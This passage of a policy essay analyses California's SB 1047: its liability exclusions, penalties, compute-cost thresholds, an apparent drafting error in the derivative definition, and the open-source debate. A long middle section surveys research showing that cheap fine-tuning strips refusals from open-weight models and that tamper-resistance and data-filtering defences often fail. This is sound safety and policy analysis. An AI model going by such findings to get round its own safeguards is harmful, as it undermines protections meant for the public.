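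Hardly anyone can train a frontier model from scratch, so the alternative would usually be another published model. If five models of equal ability were already available for download, an attacker who picked a sixth could probably have done the same damage without it. The developer of the sixth model would have a good defence under a but-for test, but the company that published first, when nothing comparable was available, would have a much weaker one.

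The exclusion for public information was stricter on this point. It applied only to harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer whose model gave out instructions for a weapon could not have used this exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model gave out the same instructions. It might still have argued that its release made no difference, and the bill did not specify how courts should apply the two exclusions together.

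The August text added the words "ordinary person," which narrowed the version the Assembly committee had called imperfect. Calvin gave the example of a model that does the work of an expert by combining obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a biological weapon. The resulting harm would count, even though anyone could in principle read the papers.

Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the harm had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care. The exclusion did not require this, since a careful developer also creates and releases models. But the penalty clause partly supports his reading, because it covered a violation "that causes" death, injury or damage. A developer that skipped a required test could have argued that the test would have found nothing, so skipping it caused no harm.

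### Contracts and penalties

The bill voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. This included standard terms that a user can only accept or refuse. A developer could not have made people who fine-tuned its model pay its penalties, even if they had agreed to do so in the licence when they downloaded it. The developer could still have forbidden dangerous uses, because a ban on misuse does not transfer liability for the developer's own violations.

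Without this clause, a developer could have passed on the financial risk of its duties by adding a paragraph to its download page. But the clause also applied to contracts between large companies. A bank that spends $9 million fine-tuning a model knows its own data far better than the original developer does, and the two might sensibly agree that the bank should bear the risk. The bill did not allow them to shift liability for the developer's violations to the bank in exchange for access to the model.

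The final text kept the maximum civil penalties from February. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model, and later ones up to 30 percent. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. In August the legislature limited the penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. A violation that led to a single death could have brought a penalty, because the harm did not have to be catastrophic.

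The bill did not make clear whether "the covered model" included the original training when a company turned someone else's covered model into a new one. A company that spent $50 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $100 million to train would have faced a maximum penalty for a first violation of $5 million if the original training was excluded, or $15 million if it was included.

These penalties were small compared with the harms at issue. Where the definition of critical harm set a figure for damage, it was $500 million, fifty times the maximum first penalty for a $100 million model. But the Attorney General could also seek damages and punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. After a catastrophe, those would have been the bigger threat to the developer.

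Under the new limit, the Attorney General could have sought civil penalties only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply before anyone was hurt, although, as Calvin noted, California courts grant such orders only where the conduct threatens irreparable injury. Brookings therefore overstated the limit when it wrote that it applied to any suit by the Attorney General.

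### What 3×10^25 operations cost

At about $0.33 per 10^18 operations, a run at the threshold of 3×10^25 operations would cost $10 million. The $10 million floor therefore made a difference only below that price, because at any higher price a run that passed the operations threshold would also have passed the dollar threshold.

Prices in 2024 were well above that. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. That is about $1 per 10^18 operations, or about $30 million for 3×10^25 operations.

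Their figure is a general estimate of training costs, whereas the bill used the average market price of rented computing. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough check. It took 30.84 million GPU-hours for 3.8×10^25 operations, so 3×10^25 operations would have taken about 24.3 million. At the Olmo 3 team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $49 million, or $1.62 per 10^18 operations. For $10 million to buy that much computing, the price would have had to fall to about 41 cents per GPU-hour.

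Mowshowitz presumed that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, and was very confident that 10^26 would cost less than $100 million. If so, the dollar amounts would have determined the outcome in nearly every case.

Cheaper computing would also have changed how the bill divided responsibility. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the smallest covered model takes 10^26 operations, and a modifier becomes responsible after adding 30 percent of that. At $0.20, the smallest covered model takes 5×10^26 operations, which cost $100 million, and a modifier becomes responsible after adding 5×10^25, which cost $10 million, or 10 percent of the original. This would have eased the Assembly committee's worry about the June threshold without a new amendment.

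### The misplaced $10 million

The enrolled text appears to contain a drafting mistake in its definition of a covered model derivative. The definition included a fine-tuned copy of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and had a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". The dollar figure should have been a maximum, like the limit on operations.

Read literally, this wording excludes almost every fine-tuned model. A run like the one behind Hermes 3, which cost a few thousand dollars, would not have produced a derivative even if the original had been a covered model. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a fine-tuned model would count as a derivative only if its fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million. Below $0.33, no fine-tuned model would count, because any run costing more than $10 million would use more than 3×10^25 operations.

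The drafters almost certainly intended a fine-tuned copy to remain a derivative unless the fine-tuning was large enough to create a new covered model. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that described the bill in July, gave the definition with the limit on operations and no condition about cost. LegiPlex shows that the cost condition was in the bill by 22 August, so it was probably added with the $10 million floor. The drafters seem to have copied the wording from the definition of a covered model, where it was correct. They did not copy the provision that would have raised the $10 million in that definition with inflation, so the $10 million in the definition of a derivative would have stayed fixed.

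A court would have had good reasons to follow the intended reading. The legislature had asked courts to interpret the bill liberally to carry out its purposes, and covering a $20 million fine-tune and an exact copy of the model but nothing in between serves no obvious purpose. But the condition appeared twice, once for the period before 2027 and once for the period after, and its wording was unambiguous. A developer facing a large penalty would have insisted on the literal reading.

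Another part of the definition might have helped, because it covered any copy of a covered model combined with other software. Fine-tuned models nearly always run inside a larger program, so a court could have called them derivatives on that ground. But the same reasoning would apply to a model that had received $50 million of fine-tuning, which would have made the threshold pointless.

Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for small fine-tunes. Its safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The developer also could not release the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would materially enable a critical harm. The literal reading would have removed the developer's duties to take reasonable care that fine-tuned versions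 had safeguards and to make those versions' actions traceable.

Several lawyers and researchers described the clause without mentioning its mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, and Pistillo and Villalobos repeated it accurately, including the cost condition. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, wrongly wrote that derivatives needed at least 3×10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, which describes a new covered model. Pillsbury, another law firm, listed fine-tuned models as derivatives with no cost condition, which matches the intended meaning but not the text. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* similarly defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. Someone else may have noticed the clause's mistake in the weeks before the veto.

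### Five cases

The following table applies both readings to five fine-tuning runs. In the first four, the original is a covered model.

| Fine-tuning run | Intended reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Derivative, within the original developer's duties | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| 2×10^25 operations, about $20 million | Derivative, within the original developer's duties | The same |
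| 4×10^25 operations for $50 million | New covered model, with the modifier as its developer | The same |
| 4×10^25 operations for $8 million | Derivative, within the original developer's duties | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| 4×10^25 operations on an original of 9×10^25 | Probably outside the bill | Probably outside the bill |

All of these were hypothetical in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 operations at the end of that year.

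The $15,000 fine-tuning run is by far the most common kind. At $1 per 10^18 operations, it uses about 1.5×10^22 operations, one two-thousandth of the threshold. The modifier has no duties on either reading, so the drafting mistake only affects whether the original developer's duties extend to the fine-tuned model.

Of the three runs that were meant to produce derivatives, only the one with 2×10^25 operations produces one under the faulty clause, and only because computing was still expensive. At $0.40 per 10^18 operations, the same run would cost $8 million, and its result would no longer be a derivative under the clause's literal wording.

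A modifier who uses 4×10^25 operations, at a cost of $50 million, takes on all the duties of a developer, including the safety protocol, the tests and the annual statement. Mowshowitz concluded that the modifier, not the original developer, was then responsible for the resulting model. That is broadly right, but the original developer's protocol also had to address the possibility that someone might use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

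The $8 million run would require a price of $0.20 per 10^18 operations, far below the 2024 estimates. It costs too little to create a new covered model, and on the literal reading it also fails both conditions for a derivative. Deleting the misplaced cost condition would not have solved this, because the run still uses more than 3×10^25 operations. The definition needed "or", so that a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative if the fine-tuning fell below either threshold. Mowshowitz's short summary of the bill stated the rule that way.

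In the last case, an outside company takes an uncovered model trained with 9×10^25 operations and adds 4×10^25 of its own, for a total of 1.3×10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the added operations apparently would not have counted, because a new covered model had to come from "fine-tuning a covered model". Nobody would then have had duties for the resulting model, even though it took more computing than the smallest covered models.

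The text leaves some room for the opposite view. The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a derivative, so the outside company's work was not legally fine-tuning. It could instead count as more training, which would put the finished model's total above 10^26 operations. This argument is stronger when one company does both stages, and Mowshowitz's summary includes a developer's own fine-tuning costs in the $100 million. It is weaker for an outsider, because the bill tied the role of developer to "initial training". SB 53 later resolved this for a developer's own runs by adding subsequent fine-tuning to the original total.

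Pistillo and Villalobos worried that companies might deliberately train a model to just below a threshold and get the rest of its ability through fine-tuning. But they did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. For the federal reporting rule then in force, which also used 10^26 operations, they proposed counting fine-tuning only when it used more than 15 percent of the original computing. In the example, the outside company adds 44 percent, so its work would count.

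They derived the 15 percent from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. The error varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they needed an improvement of about 2 percent to be confident that a model was better. Error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of computing, so a 2 percent improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much computing, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up. By this measure SB 1047's threshold was rather high for people modifying the smallest covered models, who could add almost 30 percent to the computing before becoming responsible.

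But the measure concerns general ability, and someone can remove a model's refusals without improving its general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledged exceptions for ability itself, citing a method of further training that greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computing.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one, and the new model can be up to about ten times smaller. SB 1047 would have done little to regulate distilled models, because its definition of derivatives included only copies of covered models, and a distilled model has its own weights.

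## What experiments show about fine-tuning open-weight models

Brookings gave a figure of less than $2.50 for removing a model's safeguards, and the Assembly committee had doubts about its own threshold. Both relied on evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

Most experiments on safeguards have measured how often a model refuses harmful requests. But a model that knows little about making weapons is not much more dangerous once it stops refusing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) therefore separates modifications that compromise a model's safety features from those that improve its capabilities. Someone modifying a model can do either by accident. There is very strong evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, but less evidence that it adds dangerous abilities, and those results are more mixed.

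### Removing refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after its main training, with far less data, and further fine-tuning can undo this.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi and colleagues compromised the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and did not have the model's weights. They also found that ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training, though to a lesser extent. A company that fine-tunes a model to handle customer complaints may therefore make it less safe without intending to.

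Two related studies that autumn tested Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had put through extensive safety training. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of the 13-billion-weight version for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same for versions with up to 70 billion weights, also for less than $200 and with a single processor. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of test questions.

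Newer models have not held up better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist it. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They kept the most harmful result from the trials that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

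All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples, so larger models do not seem safer in this respect. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, as Qi and colleagues had found with older models.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more meaningful. Without it, the strongest attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's general test score from 59% to 18%. The attacked model scored as very harmful on the 0-to-1 measure, but someone following its instructions for a weapon would probably have failed. Even with the limit, a wrong answer can score high if it sounds convincing.

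### Adding ability

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models alongside R1, its large reasoning model. It had made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's step-by-step answers. This made them much better at mathematics and programming for a small fraction of the cost of their original training. The new models, which DeepSeek called distilled models, were modified copies of other companies' weights. If the originals had been covered models, SB 1047 would have treated the copies as derivatives, at least on the intended reading of its definition.

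Casper and colleagues also point to cases where fine-tuning on a few examples took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. They add that researchers do not understand this hidden potential well in open-weight models.

Mathematics is a favourable case for fine-tuning, because anyone can check the answers and produce large amounts of practice material. OpenAI carried out the most thorough published test of whether fine-tuning adds dangerous ability, on gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned the model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods.

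The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

In biology, the modified model scored substantially higher than the original on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human experts. The modified model also gained some real ability, but it stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

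In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated attacks on whole networks, neither the original nor the modified model succeeded without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

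The researchers compared the results with o3, a model that OpenAI ran only on its own computers. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field.

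This is fairly good evidence about one model. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but it published results that a less careful company would never have looked for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and left out many skills. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though they thought doing so might raise the model's ability further. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already have done with those models.

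The result also depends heavily on when the model was released. An attacker who starts with a stronger model needs to add less capability, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace. Their 2025 finding that fine-tuning barely helped with hacking is therefore a poor guide to models released in late 2026.

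*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning closed a substantial part of the gap between several open-weight models and a frontier model on tasks related to chemical weapons.

### Training a model to resist attack

Developers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attacks and adjusts the weights so that the model still behaves safely afterwards. Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights). Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

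Hossain and colleagues found that TAR, a well-known protection method, lowered the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on the test of general ability, against about 45% for the unprotected one. Few developers would publish a model that had lost that much ability. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, and none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful.

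A newer method, PATCHER, simulates longer attacks and reuses each one for many training updates to save computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested it mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the protected model complied with 18% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with only ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%. The smaller improvement matters more because a developer does not know which data an attacker will choose. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases, with compliance above 90%.

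### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the original training data. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, not just remove the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

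The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions, chosen by experts, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon with the models. On the biology questions, the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, but they did about equally well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

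However, the filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

Filtering also does not suit every kind of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as using toxic language or refusing harmful requests. Whether it suits hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Milder filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability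 whose training data had not been reduced in this way.

Fine-tuning a model for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two processors for four fine-tuning runs, and a single run of the more expensive kind costs about $50. An attacker would also need suitable data and enough skill to use it, which a would-be terrorist may find harder to get than the money.

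Maiwald and colleagues tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took between 14 and 24 times 10^18 operations and cost $47 to $79. By the usual rule of thumb, that is less than half a percent of the computation used to train the model originally. Larger models cost more to restore, so the protection may grow with scale, but it was very small in the models tested.

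Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant to tampering at all. They made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little computation and left its answers the same but altered how quickly it learned. After 293 updates, the changed model correctly answered 69.3% of the questions in its fine-tuning data, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data.

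The figures from Rosati and colleagues do not quite support their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. On questions outside the fine-tuning data, the filtered model scored 45.3% before the change and 54.0% after it, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The change therefore closed about three fifths of the gap. The remaining gap may be a real effect of filtering or chance, since they ran each test only three times. Their result casts more doubt on how researchers measure resistance than on filtering, because an attacker can make such a change before starting to fine-tune.

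*DETER* (2026) reports the most promising recent result. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data and regularly adjusted the model's weights during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. For a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

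That is a twentyfold improvement, and the improvement grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million weights. But fine-tuning the larger model on 2 million tokens still costs only about a cent, at $1 per 10^18 operations. The advantage might become a serious obstacle if it kept growing up to frontier scale, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### What a developer can test before release

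Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by the most an outsider could get it to do. They consider hostile fine-tuning a necessary test before a developer releases a frontier open-weight model, and they want testers to have full access to the weights and to try other kinds of tampering too. They also recommend comparing the modified model with tools people can already get, and repeating the affected tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the training methods or the model's access to tools.

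The easiest useful test is to remove a model's refusals and measure what it can then do. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes free software for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. The software supports only two ways of removing safeguards, and its datasets are small, so a low score does not prove that a model is safe. Trying to add dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did, is much harder and requires experts in the subject.

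Someone also has to judge how dangerous the modified model is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how well people perform with its assistance. One automated test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about practical laboratory problems. Trials with people come closest to measuring the harm itself. But the field is still immature, and evaluators often do not explain how they ran their tests.

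Few developers publicly report testing their open-weight models against hostile fine-tuning, even though the first stage of testing can cost less than $200. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

Even a careful test shows only what capable people achieved with the methods and data they had at the time, and somebody may do better a year later. A developer can reduce this uncertainty, but not remove it, by giving its testers more money and expertise than most attackers have.

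### The costs beside the threshold

The following table compares these experiments with SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning, 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The operation counts for *Deep Ignorance* and DETER use the rule of six operations per weight per token. The counts for Llama 2-Chat and gpt-oss-120b are the number of operations the budget would buy at $1 per 10^18.

| Fine-tuning | Cost | Operations | Share of 3×10^25 |
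|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Up to about 2×10^20 | At most 1/150,000 |
| One attack on a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model | About $50 | 1.3×10^19 | 1/2,400,000 |
| Restoring the largest protein model | $47–79 | 1.4–2.4×10^19 | At most 1/1,250,000 |
| Matching the unfiltered model in DETER | About one cent | 1.3×10^16 | 1/2,300,000,000 |
| Budget of the attacker imagined for gpt-oss-120b | $1 million to just under $10 million | 10^24 to 10^25 | 1/30 to 1/3 |

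The last row gives the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, which may differ from what OpenAI spent. Even an attacker with that budget would have stayed below both parts of the threshold.

Covered models would have been larger than most of the models in these experiments, and larger models take more computation to fine-tune. But fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on the 305 million tokens used to attack the models in *Deep Ignorance* would still take only about 7.4×10^20 operations, one forty-thousandth of the 3×10^25 threshold. To reach the threshold with a model of that size, a modifier would have to train it on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters of the amount Meta used to train the original.

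## The argument that developers cannot answer for changes they do not control

Opponents and supporters of SB 1047 agreed that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals. Between April and September 2024, open-source developers and their investors argued that if anyone can change a published model, its original developer should not have to answer for the changes. The bill's supporters thought that a developer who knows how easily people can change a model should consider that before publishing it.

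The two sides were often discussing different versions of the bill. Most of the best-known objections predate the August amendments, and some concern duties the bill no longer contained when it reached the governor.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research group, objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) to the bill's "hazardous capability" rule, which the legislature dropped on 20 June. He argued that a developer might be liable under the rule if someone used its model to do $500 million of damage, and that no developer could ensure this would never happen. He wrote that nobody had worked out how to stop people adapting a model to harmful uses, and that open models had "no known defense" against fine-tuning that removes their safety training.

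In June, Howard made a similar argument based on the difference between releasing a model and deploying a system. A company that deploys a system, such as ChatGPT, can add filters and human oversight, but when a company releases a model's weights, recipients can remove any safeguards it attached. Howard concluded that if developers must show that a model is safe before release, they can never release one.

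Wiener had already disputed this account of the duty in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), writing on 20 May that a developer who found a catastrophic risk would have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" it, since zero risk would be impossible. Mowshowitz made the same point about the final text, which required nobody to prove that a model was safe. Ng had also mentioned jailbreaks, prompts that trick even closed models into giving harmful answers. Mowshowitz replied that a developer should either find a defence that works or test its model assuming some users will jailbreak it.

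Ng was largely right about refusals, and later experiments have supported him. But his conclusion follows only if the law requires a guarantee. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model does with its refusals removed, or publish a less capable version. None of these is certain to work, but a developer can do all of them with reasonable care.

Howard also thought that the bill might not cover large open models. The bill defined an AI model by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and he argued that a base model only predicts words. He later added a note that, according to information from the Assembly privacy committee, the drafters had meant this definition for whole systems. His reading was strained even without that note, because the definition covered any outputs that can influence an environment, and a base model's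 words can do so once somebody connects the model to other software.

### Motors, blenders and word processors

In his best-known argument, Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose the useful products along with the harmful ones. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and Ng cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the general principle that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models.

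Other critics used similar comparisons. Howard's submission on the April text, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a web browser, a calculator and a word processor, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody will misuse them. On 8 August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, wrote in a joint letter to Wiener that the developer of a word processor cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note (Mozilla, 2024).

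The comparison works well for many harms. For example, a model's safety in a hospital depends mostly on the product around it and on who checks the answers.

This argument works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A motor is a small part of a guided bomb, and a bomb-maker who cannot get one motor can buy another. A word processor is barely more useful than a pen for writing a ransom note. But a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would supply the expertise the novice lacks. It would be more like a motor that anyone could turn into a guided bomb for $200, at a time when no other motor on sale could do this. An inspector could learn a lot about the danger of that motor without examining the products that use it.

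Wiener's May letter made a similar distinction. He wanted the bill to cover only risks well beyond those of existing tools, and contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine can also explain, with using it to design a new biological weapon. The final text accordingly excluded harms from publicly available information and harms that the developer had not materially enabled. Mowshowitz therefore rejected the comparison with code editors, which hackers also use, because a hacker who lost one editor could do the same damage with another.

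So a law written in these terms would have posed little risk to the makers of ordinary general-purpose tools. The analogy assumes that AI models will remain ordinary in this sense, which was one of the main points in dispute.

Howard suggested regulating deployed systems instead of released models. His rule would have counted the total computing behind every model in a system, including merged and fine-tuned ones, and covered systems a company used only internally. The advantage is that testers could examine a product as people use it. But if a criminal group downloads a model and removes its refusals, the group is the deployer, and it is unlikely to run the required tests. Howard acknowledged that another developer could always remove an open-source system's safeguards, and that regulation of this kind can only define what is legal.

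### Whether the person who misuses the model should answer alone

Meta wrote to Wiener after the bill gained its $100 million threshold in June. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* (2024) reports that Meta objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might have to answer for how others used their technology. In the same letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman called the obligations on open-source providers "unrealistic".

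In Fortune on 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) similarly objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the person who misused the model. She thought developers, particularly "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use. However, the bill's threshold for original developers was $100 million in training costs, which few budding coders would reach, and the bill concerned only catastrophic uses.

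Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to holding car manufacturers liable for every accident involving a car that its driver had modified. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, his firm added that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm wanted the law to punish bad conduct rather than regulate the technology.

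No supporter of developer responsibility proposed to excuse the attacker. The law often holds two parties responsible for one injury, such as a burglar and the security company that forgot to lock the door. Holding only the attacker responsible may also fail in practice, because the attacker may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and a fine is unlikely to deter someone already willing to kill thousands of people.

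These practical reasons are not enough by themselves, since they would equally justify making any rich bystander pay. The developer must also have done something wrong. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, said in the GovTech article that a company should take responsibility if it imposes such a severe risk on the public "without good justification". Mowshowitz likewise stressed that a developer would answer for someone else's harmful fine-tuning only if it had itself failed to take care.

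Mozilla and its co-signatories took a more careful position. They accepted that responsibility is shared and wanted the law to divide it according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. This principle supports giving some duties to downstream modifiers, though it doesn't exempt original developers, who choose the training data, run the tests and decide whether to publish. The open-source groups had the better argument on this point, because the bill gave almost no duties to modifiers below the fine-tuning threshold. A company that spent $9 million fine-tuning a covered model on weapons research would not have had to test the result.

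The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended the bill as "positive and reasonable" in a Fortune article (Bengio, 2024). *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports his view that a developer cannot deal with the irreversible risks of open models by forbidding illegal activity in its terms of service. This is a fair criticism of leaving all responsibility to whoever modifies the model, because a licence mainly restrains people who intend to obey it.

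Some fears went well beyond the bill's provisions. The chief executive of a weather-forecasting company told reporters he would be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to start a fire. He also said the bill didn't cover his company's model at the time.

### Tracing what a modified model does

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, published his objections in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* on 23 August, after the main amendments. Brooks (2024) argued that the duty to make a model's actions traceable required a level of surveillance incompatible with open release. He compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. People who run an open model on their own machines can keep their data private, and he thought developers could not be expected to track what they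 do.

The duty did not necessarily require monitoring. Mowshowitz pointed out that it required only reasonable care, and contrasted it with AB 3211, another California bill that year, which called for 99% reliable watermarks. Colour laser printers are a precedent close to Brooks's example. Many add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the machine's serial number, so investigators can sometimes trace a page to a printer even though the manufacturer never saw what anyone printed. A developer can try to train a similar hidden pattern into a model's output.

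But fine-tuning may erase a pattern from an open-weight model, whereas a printer's owner cannot easily reprogram the printer. Even if the pattern survived, it would identify only the original model, because every copy carries the same pattern. The bill asked for a way to attribute harm to the particular derivative that caused it. To mark each derivative separately, the original developer would have to know that it existed.

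Brooks was therefore right that developers of open-weight models could do little to meet this duty. But the duty applied only as far as was reasonably possible, so a developer with no workable method would probably not have broken the law, and the rule would likely have had little effect on open-weight models.

Brooks also objected to the duty to use "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification, calling this duty the chief threat to open models. He overlooked that the only derivatives it covered were those the developer controlled. The separate duty to put safeguards in place before release had no such limit, so it would have been a better target.

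### Standards that a jury would define

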